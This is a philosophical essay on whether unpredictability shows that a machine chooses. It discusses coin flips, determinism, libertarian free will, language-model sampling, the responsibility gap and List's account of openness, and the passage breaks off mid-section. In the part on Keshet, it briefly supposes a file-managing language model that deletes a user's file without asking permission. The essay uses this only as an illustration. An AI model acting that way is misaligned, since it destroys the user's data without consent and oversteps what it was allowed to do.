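# Does unpredictability show that a machine chooses? The coin-flip argument and the gradient from simple programs to large neural networks

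## The question, and what "unpredictable" can mean

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it would take for a machine to choose something, as opposed to merely producing an output. Part of the disagreement concerns prediction. A chatbot such as ChatGPT will often answer the same question in two different ways, and the engineers who built it usually cannot say beforehand which answer will come. It is tempting to take this as a sign that the program does more than follow its programming. The reasoning has three steps:

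1. We cannot predict what the system will do.
2. What we cannot predict is not merely mechanical.
3. So the system chooses.

The coin-flip reply is that nobody can predict a coin toss either, and the coin chooses nothing.

How much that reply achieves depends on what "cannot predict" means, and the phrase covers at least four situations.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Sometimes an outcome is a matter of chance in the strict sense, meaning that no further information would remove the uncertainty. Many household smoke alarms contain a speck of radioactive metal, and on most readings of quantum mechanics, nothing about a given atom in it determines when that atom will decay. Eagle (2005) notes in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, however, that quantum mechanics may yet turn out to be deterministic, as it is in David Bohm's version. The everyday use of "random" blurs the difference between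 chance and unpredictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats "haphazardly", "unpredictably" and "by chance" as distinct notions, and ties chance to physical probability.

Far more often, the observer lacks information. A face-down playing card already is or isn't the seven of clubs, and a dealer who peeked knows which. The same is very likely true of a tossed coin, the standard example of a chance event. Its speed and spin, the height of the hand and the hardness of the table determine how it lands, but the person who calls heads can't measure them in time. Eagle thinks it would be an embarrassment for philosophy if its only analysis of randomness forced us to call coin tossing indeterministic.

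An outcome can also be unpredictable because the observer has all the information but too little time to work it out. The prices in a full trolley determine the total, but a shopper who can add and has read every price tag may still not know it before the till shows it. The same happens with larger systems when working out what they will do takes longer than waiting for them to do it.

The remaining source of unpredictability is opacity. Suppose someone inherits a spreadsheet from a colleague who has left, with thousands of formulas that refer to one another. The new owner can inspect every cell and understand each formula alone, but cannot explain why the figure at the bottom comes out as it does. Opacity is slightly different from the other sources because it is primarily a failure to explain. The new owner may learn from experience that a higher discount always lowers the bottom figure,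 and predict it quite well without understanding it. But experience is little help in an unfamiliar case, and someone who cannot reason from the formulas has little else to rely on.

### Predictability needs an observer, determinism does not

In three of these cases, changing only the observer would make the outcome predictable. The card player could peek at the card, the shopper could use a calculator, and the spreadsheet's owner could spend a month studying the formulas.

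Eagle builds this into his definition. A prediction requires a predictor with certain powers of measurement and calculation, a theory the predictor accepts, the system's present state as far as the predictor can determine it, and a length of time. It gives a probability for each state the system might be in at the end of that time. An event is unpredictable for that predictor if the best available prediction gives it a probability below 1. It is random if knowing the present state doesn't change the probability given by the theory alone. The definition allows for degrees. A fine day makes another fine day more likely, so tomorrow's weather is unpredictable without being fully random. The last ten tosses of a fair coin don't change the probability of heads on the next toss, which stays at one half.

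He uses a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher to show that the same thing can be unpredictable to one person and predictable to another. A woman claims that she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. Experimenters give her eight cups, four of them with the milk first. The order must be random to her, but the experimenters must know it to interpret her answers.

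Predictability also depends on the theory being used. An engineer using thermodynamics can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder but not the path of a single molecule, because thermodynamics does not describe individual molecules.

A system is deterministic, regardless of any observer, if its complete present state fixes its next state. Eagle uses a version taken from other philosophers, in which any two possible histories that agree at one moment agree at all moments. For a machine that takes input, the complete state has to include the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes a similar point with the example of a woman who stays outdoors to admire a bright star. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she would do, because the starlight had not yet reached it.

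People confuse determinism with predictability largely because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century described determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Karl Popper was still defining determinism through predictability in 1982. But for humans and other finite observers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic system can be impossible for any real forecaster to predict, most famously when it is chaotic and tiny measurement errors grow very fast. An indeterministic world can also be almost entirely predictable. The same entry gives the example of a world that runs like clockwork except that once in a thousand years, somewhere in a vast region of space, a particle appears from nowhere,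 which a forecaster would hardly ever notice.

Eagle also excludes predicting a system by running an exact copy of it to see what the original will do. He calls this "prediction by cheating" and excludes it because a prediction, in his account, should be a reasoned judgement about behaviour not yet seen. The exclusion makes no difference for coins and weather, since nobody can make the copy, but it matters for computer programs, because anyone who has the files can copy them exactly.

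### Agent, choice and free will

The word "chooses" in the third line needs defining, as "predict" does in the first. An agent here means a system that acts toward goals on the basis of states that represent how things are. An agent chooses when it settles on one of several options because of its goals or reasons. Free will is the capacity to choose among alternatives and to control the resulting action, though accounts differ on what else it requires.

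Other writers set the bar for agency higher or lower than this, and some of the dispute about machines comes only from that difference. The lowest bar is in computer science, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent "is just something that acts" (quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions than people who study human behaviour, and adopts a somewhat stricter idea, that an agent would act differently if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat seems to fail this condition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on as the temperature fell.

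Philosophers of action mostly require more. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. The entry also describes a "minimal agency" that needs no mental representation and that even bacteria have. Machines don't qualify for this either, because a minimal agent must keep itself alive through its own metabolism. At the demanding end, *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, and concludes that present AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. Russell and Norvig would call the same systems agents, though the two sides could still agree on all the facts about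 the software.

The debate about free will is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Most early modern philosophers, according to the entry, recognised two aspects of it, the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to. Determinism does not threaten freedom in that sense. Critics including Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant replied that she must also have been able to want something else, and that she herself, not her desires, must cause her actions.

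An argument about one of these three things therefore does not carry over to the others. If a program is proved to be deterministic, it has no free will according to philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism. It may still be an agent, because under the standard theory agency depends on what caused a movement, not on whether anything else could have happened. A program that is an agent may have only one way to reach its goal, and so have nothing to choose. And a person who picks the soup over the salad because it is cold outside has made a choice even if, as some hold, nobody has free will.

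The argument from unpredictability is about choice, though people often draw conclusions about free will from it too. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks unpredictability is the wrong test for both. To find out whether an AI system has free will, he argues, we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it then does, not whether the system is unpredictable or its algorithms indeterministic.

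### From a coin to a working agent

Six systems, in order of how complicated their workings are, make the comparison easier to follow.

A coin has no real input and no internal workings, and it lands on one side or the other. A thermostat has an input, the temperature, and a rule that turns the heating on below the set point and off above it. A lookup table is a list that pairs every possible input with an output. A table for noughts and crosses that lists the right reply to every position will never lose a game, although it calculates nothing. A lookup table is the simplest case of an input-output device, a system we describe only by which outputs follow which inputs, and with what probabilities.

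Chess has too many positions to list, so a traditional chess program works out each move during the game. It follows many possible continuations some way ahead, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Its programmers wrote these rules and can read them, but they still lose to the program, which they presumably wouldn't if they could foresee its moves.

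Nobody writes the rules for a trained network. The network is a very long series of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, often billions of them. An automatic procedure adjusts these settings little by little until the outputs match a large set of examples. Engineers can print out every setting but, like the person with the inherited spreadsheet, they mostly cannot tell from the numbers why a given input led to a given output.

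A language model, a network trained on text, is at the top of the ladder when it acts in a loop with tools. Ordinary software passes the model's text to a web browser or a program that runs code, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. *Governing AI Agents* uses "AI agents" for systems that build on language models in this way and carry out complex tasks on someone's behalf. A small difference early in a run can change everything after it, for example if one word leads the system to open a different file.

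The order does not indicate which of the six are agents, since that is the matter in dispute. Unpredictability also does not rise steadily along the ladder, because the coin is at the bottom and is much harder to predict than the thermostat or the lookup table.

### How a language model produces its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. With $s_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability is

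$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and after the text "She drank a cup of" it gives "tea" a score of 2, "coffee" 1 and "milk" 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the formula first doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become about 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "tea" rises to about 87%.

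| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| milk | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. A lower temperature concentrates the probabilities on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads them more evenly.

The software then draws a token at random, a step called sampling, by generating a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "tea", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "coffee", and anything higher gives "milk". With the same scores, 0.80 would give "coffee" at temperature 1 and "tea" at temperature 0.5. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text.

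The random number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a small deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks patternless. In principle, the same model given the same text, seed and settings will produce the same answer, word for word. A user who cannot see the seed lacks information that the machine contains, and so is in the same position as the card player.

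At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time, which here is "tea". Two runs can still differ, because graphics chips may add long columns of numbers in an order that varies with the load on the server. The rounding errors depend on that order, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher.

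*AI Narrative Breakdown* attributes ChatGPT's varying results to random parameters that its developers deliberately built in, and so to their decisions rather than to any agency in the program. Apart from the effect of rounding, this correctly explains why the same question can get two different answers. It doesn't explain the scores, which the network computes before the random draw. Even without the draw, at temperature zero, someone who has no copy of the network to run can't predict what a long answer will contain. With the draw, the next word can still be almost certain. If "tea" scores 10 and the other two options score 0, "tea" comes up more than 999 times in 1,000 at temperature 1.

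## Why an unpredictable outcome need not be a choice

A coin flip is purely mechanical, even though we cannot predict it. This disproves the claim that whatever we cannot predict is more than mechanical, and the argument that the machine chooses depends on that claim.

Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* points out that someone guessing a coin flip only lacks information. A defender of the argument may therefore say that real choices are unpredictable for a different reason, perhaps true chance, a calculation that takes too long, or workings that nobody can explain. But each of these also occurs without choice. An atom in a smoke alarm decays by chance, the total for a trolley of shopping can take too long to add up, and an inherited spreadsheet can produce a figure that nobody can explain.

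The coin shows only that an unpredictable outcome need not be a choice. A stranger on a train chooses her words, even though nobody can predict exactly what she will say next. Arguing that a chatbot chooses nothing because it is unpredictable, like a coin, would therefore be as bad as arguing that it chooses because it is unpredictable. Whether a chatbot chooses has to depend on something else about it.

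### Unpredictability as weak evidence

Unpredictability could be evidence of choice without proving it, if agents are unpredictable more often than other things are. Similarly, a wet pavement makes it more likely that it rained but doesn't prove it, since someone may have washed a car.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose that 1% of all opaque devices are agents, that 90% of the agents are unpredictable, and that 60% of the other devices are unpredictable too. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted. Out of 10,000 devices there would then be:

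| | Unpredictable | Predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other devices | 5,940 | 3,960 | 9,900 |
| All devices | 6,030 | 3,970 | 10,000 |

Someone who picks a device and finds it unpredictable has one of the 6,030 in the first column, of which 90 are agents. In symbols, with $A$ for "agent" and $U$ for "unpredictable",

$$P(A \mid U) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.603} \approx 0.015$$

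The probability has gone up only from 1% to about 1.5%, because so many devices that aren't agents are also unpredictable.

The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 90 to 60. If 90% of the other devices were unpredictable too, observing unpredictability would not change the probability that a device is an agent. If agents were unpredictable less often than other devices, the observation would lower that probability. This is plausible, since a system that reliably pursues a goal can be easier to predict than a coin. With a rate of 50% for agents and 60% for the rest, the probability would fall from 1% to about 0.8%.

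Seeing more surprising outputs does not keep strengthening the evidence that a device is an agent. An observer who treated each one as new evidence would multiply the odds of agency by 1.5 each time, and after twelve surprises would put the probability at about 57%. The same calculation would make a coin a probable agent within a minute or so. This is a mistake because the twelve surprises all have one source. Once the observer has found that the device is unpredictable, she should expect more unpredictable outputs whether it is an agent or not.

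Finding out why a device is unpredictable can remove even the small increase. If she opens the case and finds that a random number generator accounts for all the variation, the variation is no longer evidence of agency. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the difference usually comes from random sampling.

Other observations could be much stronger evidence that a device is an agent. Suppose that 80% of agents, but only 2% of other devices, find a new route to the same result when someone blocks the usual one. Seeing a device do this would raise the probability that it is an agent from 1% to about 29%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that useful evidence has to be something that systems without goals rarely do. Unpredictability is weak evidence because such systems are often hard to predict.

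### Chance in human decisions

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before there were chatbots. Some of them, called libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics), hold that people have free will and could not have it if determinism were true. The obvious worry is that an undetermined decision is just a matter of chance, like a coin toss.

Peter van Inwagen, who himself believes in free will, turned the worry into an argument. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing about the world beforehand settles what she will do. She lies. Now imagine that God winds the universe back to the moment before and lets it run again, thousands of times. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

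1. As the replays go on, the share in which Alice lies will almost certainly settle at some definite figure, say 30%.
2. If it does, Alice had a 30% chance of lying on the original occasion.
3. An act with a definite chance beforehand is like the toss of a weighted coin, and so is not free.

If this is right, chance does more than fail to establish free will. It rules it out.

Most critics reject the third step, but Buchak rejects the first. Van Inwagen expects the share of lies to settle because of the law of large numbers, which says that the proportion of heads in many tosses tends towards the coin's chance of landing heads. But the law applies only to events that have a fixed chance, and the argument was supposed to show that Alice's act has one. Buchak describes a sequence, consistent with the story, in which Alice lies once, tells the truth nine times, lies ninety times, tells the truth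 nine hundred times, and so on. The share of lies is 91% after 100 replays, about 9% after 1,000 and about 91% again after 10,000, and it never settles. A free act might therefore have no definite probability before the agent acts. Buchak doesn't claim that human acts are like this, only that the argument gives no reason to think they aren't. Uncertainty without probabilities is also central to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of free will.

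Another reply, which Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* attributes to the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, is that "chance" has two meanings. An event can be chancy because its probability beforehand was less than 1, or because it happens without intention or purpose. Alice's lie is chancy in the first sense but need not be in the second, since she may have planned it and had her reasons. People can make the same mistake about machines when they conclude that an output had no intention or purpose behind it because it was random.

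Shabo thinks that van Inwagen's worry survives, and restates it without the word "chance". In his example, Clara turns the key on a machine that uses quantum effects to light either a red lamp or a white one, each with a probability of one half. It may be up to Clara whether a lamp lights, but which lamp lights isn't up to anyone. Shabo then asks what makes an undetermined decision of Clara's any different, if everything about her up to that moment would have been the same had she decided the other way. He doesn't claim to prove that nothing does, but he thinks that libertarians need to answer this question and haven't.

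Suppose two friends can't agree on a restaurant, so they toss a coin, heads for the Italian and tails for the Thai, and it comes up tails. They chose the two restaurants, chose to let a coin decide between them, and chose to accept the result instead of making it best of three, but they didn't choose how the coin landed. The toss made the outcome harder to predict, but the only choices were the friends' decisions about how to use it.

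People sometimes have a good reason to make themselves unpredictable. If a footballer always shoots penalties to the left, goalkeepers will soon start diving that way, so she may decide to vary her shots at random. Her unpredictability is then the result of a choice. But unpredictability alone doesn't show that she made one, because a footballer with bad aim is unpredictable too.

### Kane's reply

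Robert Kane spent decades defending a libertarian view against the charge that it reduces free will to luck. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) argues that free will requires ultimate responsibility, the power to originate at least some of one's own ends. This does not require every free act to be undetermined. An honest person may return a wallet without hesitation because of her character, and still be responsible if some earlier undetermined decisions helped to form that character.

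Those earlier decisions are the ones that matter, and Kane thinks they happen when a person is torn. Suppose she finds a wallet, believes she should return it and badly wants the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Kane holds that she tries to make both decisions at once, and that the outcome is undetermined. Whichever decision she makes, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, and for a reason she had. Kane compares her to a man who hits a glass tabletop to break it. Whether the glass will break may be undetermined, but if it does, the man broke it, and he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have broken.

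The encyclopedia entry gives several objections. It is unclear what trying to make one particular decision would be, as opposed to trying to decide. Trying to make two incompatible decisions at once also seems irrational. The hardest objection to answer seems to be that Kane needs to explain what makes the efforts themselves free, since the man in the table example is responsible for the broken glass because he was free in *trying* to break it. Kane traces the efforts to character and motives that come from earlier free choices, but that leaves a child's earliest free choices unexplained. The entry concludes that the efforts don't appear to help against the charge of luck.

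Even if Kane is right, his theory doesn't support inferring choice from unpredictability. In his theory, a person's efforts and reasons make the outcome their own, and indeterminism only leaves room for those efforts and reasons. An undetermined process without them is like Clara's lamp. Libertarians and their critics disagree about whether an undetermined event can be a free choice, but neither side thinks that being undetermined is enough to make it one.

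### Agency as relative to the observer

One view is unaffected by these arguments because it denies that agency is a further fact to be inferred from unpredictability. It holds that a system has agency for an observer who can neither explain nor predict what it does, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the system has agency apart from any observer.

The view concerns a deeper failure of prediction called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, in which the observer can't even attach reliable probabilities to what might happen. The coin is not a counterexample, because in a sense we predict coins very well. We know that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads, with no pattern, and people can run a lottery on that knowledge.

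Linking unpredictability with choice has some basis, since whether something seems to choose can depend on how well the observer can predict it. A writer whose word processor keeps moving her pictures may feel that the program is out to get her, while its programmer sees a bug. Someone who learns that a friend always rolls away when cornered in a fighting game may begin to feel that he is playing against the computer, and a stronger player may feel the same about him. To a being that could predict everything people do, perhaps people would seem mechanical too.

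One objection to treating unpredictability as a sign of choice is that weather forecasts often fail, but hardly anyone now thinks a storm is trying to do something. A defender can reply that forecasters give usable probabilities for rain, and that people without forecasts believed in storm gods. Even today, someone who ran from a tornado and found it in front of her at every turn would probably feel hunted.

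But if a tornado kept finding her, she would have some evidence that something was steering it, because tornadoes don't follow people by accident. That evidence would be the pursuit, a regular and fairly predictable pattern, and not her failure to foresee the next turn. The defender might answer that her own running may disturb the air and draw the tornado after her without her knowing it, so that it looks like an agent to her but isn't one. This is possible, but it damages the view, because if she can be wrong about the tornado, then whether it is an agent doesn't depend only on what she can explain and predict.

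Predictable agents are a further difficulty for the view that unpredictability shows choice. The friend who always rolls away when cornered is still trying not to get hit. A programmer who wrote a simulated robot may know every line of its code and still find it natural to say that the robot is looking for food. And the friend may seem robotic less because he is predictable than because he is predictably wrong. If he always found the best move and his opponent could see why it was best, the opponent would be more likely to call him good than mechanical.

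The defender's best answer is that words such as "trying" are useful shorthand for observers who can't work out the details, and that a perfect predictor wouldn't need them. The disagreement is then about whether "this is an agent" means anything more than "it is useful for us to describe this as an agent." If it doesn't, some odd results follow. A chess program would be an agent for the novice it is beating but not for the engineer who wrote it, even during the same game. The program could also lose its agency, without changing at all, because the novice read the manual. These results don't follow if agency is defined by a system's goals and its representations of how things are, because those don't depend on what an observer knows.

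The view may well be right about when machines *feel* like agents to us, and psychologists have tested something close to it. But if it explains only that feeling, every machine that feels like an agent could still be no more an agent than a thermostat is.

### What the random draw in a language model shows

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the point about randomness to language models as part of a larger argument that they cannot be morally responsible. The argument runs:

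1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the two things in step 2, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

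Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. Keshet calls it intrinsic when a state means something to the system that has it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken, and its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. Keshet illustrates treating an action as one's own by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.

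Keshet discusses sampling in the fourth step, granting that the variation between runs can look like choosing among alternatives but answering that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This is the coin-flip argument again, and it succeeds against someone who cites the varying answers as a sign of choice.

It is less clear how the coin-flip argument supports the conclusion that language models don't choose. For example, a model managing someone's files might give a 97% probability to the token that begins a request for permission and 3% to the token that begins a delete command. Suppose the random draw selects the second token and the model deletes a file. The draw explains why this run ended in a deletion when most wouldn't have, but not why the probability was 3% rather than 30%, or why it might drop to almost nothing when the user mentions that she has no backup. If anything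 in the system deserves to be called weighing reasons, it happens when the network computes those probabilities, and a critic who looks only at the draw overlooks that computation.

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the model asks for permission on every run, apart from the occasional effect of rounding. The network is the same as before and computes the same scores, so it isn't believable that removing the draw would make the model stop choosing or start. Randomness is therefore not a reason to think that the model chooses or that it doesn't. Keshet would probably agree, since he lists this setting, under the name greedy decoding, among the ordinary ways of producing output, and his other objections apply to it equally. The fourth step therefore has to rest on those objections.

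Van Inwagen imagined God replaying a decision, but anyone can replay a language model's output. Pruss (2022) lists three results that replaying a decision might have: the proportions of the outcomes settle somewhere between all and nothing, every replay comes out the same, or the proportions never settle. A language model gives the first result when the software draws fresh random numbers, and the second when it reuses the old seed or runs at temperature zero (rounding aside). Buchak kept the third possibility open for human beings, but it isn't available for a language model because the software computes a definite probability for every token. Someone who thinks that free acts can't have definite probabilities beforehand therefore has a reason to deny that language models have free will, and this reason wouldn't automatically apply to people. For the many philosophers who reject that premise,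 the replays don't help settle whether language models have free will.

Keshet's remaining arguments for the fourth step are about meaning. He cites John Searle's argument that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning unless something connects them to the world. He adds that models which also process images and sound still rely too heavily on text. Philosophers have disputed these serious arguments for decades, but they have nothing to do with prediction and would apply equally to a model whose every word we could predict. They also depend on the claim that a network is only an input-output map, which is disputed too.

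Keshet's answer to compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, is weaker. He accepts that free will may not need indeterminism and may come down to responding to reasons and owning one's actions, but he says language models fail this test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. A statistical description doesn't settle whether a process also responds to reasons, just as a neuroscientist can describe a person's decision as a pattern of firing cells without showing that the person had no reasons for it. A compatibilist would want to find out whether the model does respond to reasons, for example by changing the reasons and seeing whether the output changes in the right way.

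Keshet writes that sampling is not used in training. This is true when a network learns to predict text, but developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many answers to a problem and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The random draws therefore help shape the network. That doesn't make them choices, but it does mean that the network and the randomness are not always unrelated.

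Even if all five steps are sound, they are about moral responsibility, which requires more than choice. A two-year-old who insists on the red cup over the blue one has chosen a cup, but nobody would hold her morally responsible for much. A language model could fail all of Keshet's conditions for responsibility and still, like the two-year-old, settle on one option because of a goal. To rule that out, Keshet would need to show that the model has no goals or representations of its own, and only the paper's arguments about meaning bear on this.

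### When nobody could have predicted the machine

Unpredictability also features in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where Matthias argues that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory create situations where nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. Normally a manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and the operating manual passes control to the user. The user is then responsible for what happens if the device works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

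This arrangement fails when the machine learns. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system in a tall office building adjusts itself to the traffic it observes and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this particular failure. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. A neural network doesn't even contain a list of what it has learned that somebody could check. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the gap in responsibility.

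This argument doesn't show that the machine is responsible instead, or even that it made a decision of its own. Matthias does write of decisions by the control software and of behaviour that we must attribute to the machine itself. But we also attribute a flood to a burst dam without thinking that the dam decided anything. He says in a note that he will not discuss whether such systems are really intelligent, because the gap "concerns the human part" of the relationship between people and machines. Responsibility that no human bears does not have to belong to anything else, as one of his own examples shows. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame for this, and nobody would think of blaming the vehicle.

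The makers may still be responsible. A warehouse owner who stores fireworks next to a school can't predict which spark will set them off, or on what day, but we would still blame her because she could foresee the danger. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as separate from responsibility for the specific failure. Responsibility for the sale may be more important, though. The friends who tossed a coin for dinner chose to toss it even though they didn't choose tails, and a company that releases a learning machine is in a similar position.

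More than twenty years later, there is still no agreement. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who follow Matthias in thinking that the gap cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it, and lists several proposals in between. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap still had no accepted solution and that people had brought more unpredictable AI into their lives. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends his argument to chatbots that people turn to for advice. Researchers, product designers, companies, regulators and users all influence such a chatbot, but none of them controls a particular answer, and each can blame the others.

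Keshet, by contrast, leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions. If he is right that machines aren't responsible, and Matthias is right that people sometimes aren't either, then some harms are nobody's responsibility. That would be uncomfortable for courts and victims, but the discomfort isn't evidence that the machine chose anything.

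## Whether a choice can be predictable

Predictability might still show that a system isn't choosing, even if unpredictability doesn't show that it is. People often reason this way about computers. They argue, for example, that a chess program doesn't choose its next move because its code and the position on the board determine that move, and anyone with a copy of the program can find out what it will be.

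But people can be just as predictable, and for very different reasons. It is safe to predict that a prisoner will be in his cell at midnight, because the door is locked. It is also safe to predict that a guest who is enjoying a party will still be there in ten minutes, even though she could leave.

### Predicting from reasons and from the mechanism

List uses himself as an example. He prefers drinks without alcohol and always orders one at restaurants, so friends who know this can predict what he will order. He argues that he still faces a choice each time and could order wine. If he started ordering at random, his friends would predict his order less accurately. They succeed because he chooses for a reason they understand, so their success is hardly evidence that he isn't choosing.

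An outsider could in principle make the same prediction from physics alone. Suppose a laboratory had a complete description of List's body and the restaurant, and a computer fast enough to work out what every atom would do next. It could predict the sounds he makes to the waiter even if nobody in the laboratory knew what alcohol was. This seems more threatening to the idea that he chooses, because his preferences don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

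His reasons may still be part of the laboratory's calculation under another description. If his dislike of alcohol is a pattern of brain activity, a calculation that tracks the activity also tracks the dislike, even if nobody calls it that. His friends and the laboratory would then be describing the same process at different levels of detail. But the laboratory could predict a thermostat's behavior by the same method, so a successful prediction doesn't show that a system has reasons either.

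Anyone who has a language model's files can predict its answer at temperature zero from the mechanism, by running a copy. Doing so won't show whether the model had anything like a reason for that answer.

### Fixed in detail, open at the level of agency

Even if List orders juice for a reason, it may seem that he couldn't have ordered wine if the state of his atoms had already settled the matter. Hobbes and Hume would answer that he could have, because he would have ordered wine if he had wanted to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) thinks this answer is too easy, because a person with a deep obsession may be unable even to try to do anything else. He also thinks a general ability isn't enough. A pianist who usually plays a Beethoven sonata perfectly but freezes at an audition has the general ability to play it but can't use it there. List concludes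 that the alternative must really be possible for the agent.

This looks hard to combine with determinism. *No Easy Compatibilism* explains that philosophers who tried to combine the two have usually had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and that many of their colleagues find this unacceptable. List denies neither, and asks instead what we should hold fixed when we call something possible.

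*The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a post for general readers on The Brains Blog, explains the answer with a diagram of a system that we can describe in more or less detail. A smaller example is a toy lamp with a hidden wheel. The wheel has four positions and moves to the next one every second, always in the same order. The lamp is off in positions 1 and 2, and on in positions 3 and 4.

| Wheel now | Lamp now | Wheel next | Lamp next |
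|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 2 | off |
| 2 | off | 3 | on |
| 3 | on | 4 | on |
| 4 | on | 1 | off |

The positions of the wheel are the lamp's micro-states, which describe it in full detail. "Off" and "on" are its macro-states, and each groups two micro-states. The lamp is deterministic in its micro-states, so someone who knows that the wheel is in position 2 can say for certain that the lamp will come on. It is open in its macro-states, because a lamp that is off may stay off (from position 1) or come on (from position 2).

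In symbols, let $f$ be the rule that moves the wheel and $m$ the grouping into "off" and "on". The macro-states are deterministic only if

$$m(x) = m(y) \quad \text{always implies} \quad m(f(x)) = m(f(y)).$$

The lamp breaks this condition, because $m(1)$ and $m(2)$ are both "off" while $m(f(1))$ is "off" and $m(f(2))$ is "on".

List thinks the same can be true of people. Wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen is a macro-state, and many different arrangements of brain cells could produce it. Some of these might lead the person to go to the kitchen, and others might not. He argues that because psychology and the social sciences describe people by what they want and believe, we should ask what is possible for a person given that kind of description, not given the position of every atom.

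The lamp doesn't choose, and neither does a coin, even though "about to be tossed" is a macro-state that either heads or tails can follow. List agrees that openness isn't enough for choice. He also requires that the system be an agent with goals and that its own mental states control what it does. He denies that openness for an agent is the same as randomness. A diner with a menu of twenty drinks has twenty options even if everyone at the table knows which one he will order.

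List says that determinism in psychology itself would refute free will as he understands it. But if a diner's macro-state includes his preferences, and those preferences lead to the same order every time, this small part of his psychology already looks deterministic. List can reply that our theories of behaviour distinguish what an agent could choose from what he will choose, and that the diner could still choose wine. That seems right for one dependable habit, but it is less clear what List should say about a person whose every decision followed from her known beliefs and desires.

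### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The obvious objection is that the wheel, which we can't see, already determines the lamp's next state. We can sometimes predict that state even without seeing the wheel, because the lamp has to come on once it has been off for two seconds.

A larger system could be harder to predict. Imagine an endless row of printed digits moving past a small window that shows one digit at a time. If the digits have no pattern, seeing the earlier ones doesn't help a viewer predict the next. But the next digit is already printed, so the viewer is guessing at something fixed, as with a face-down card.

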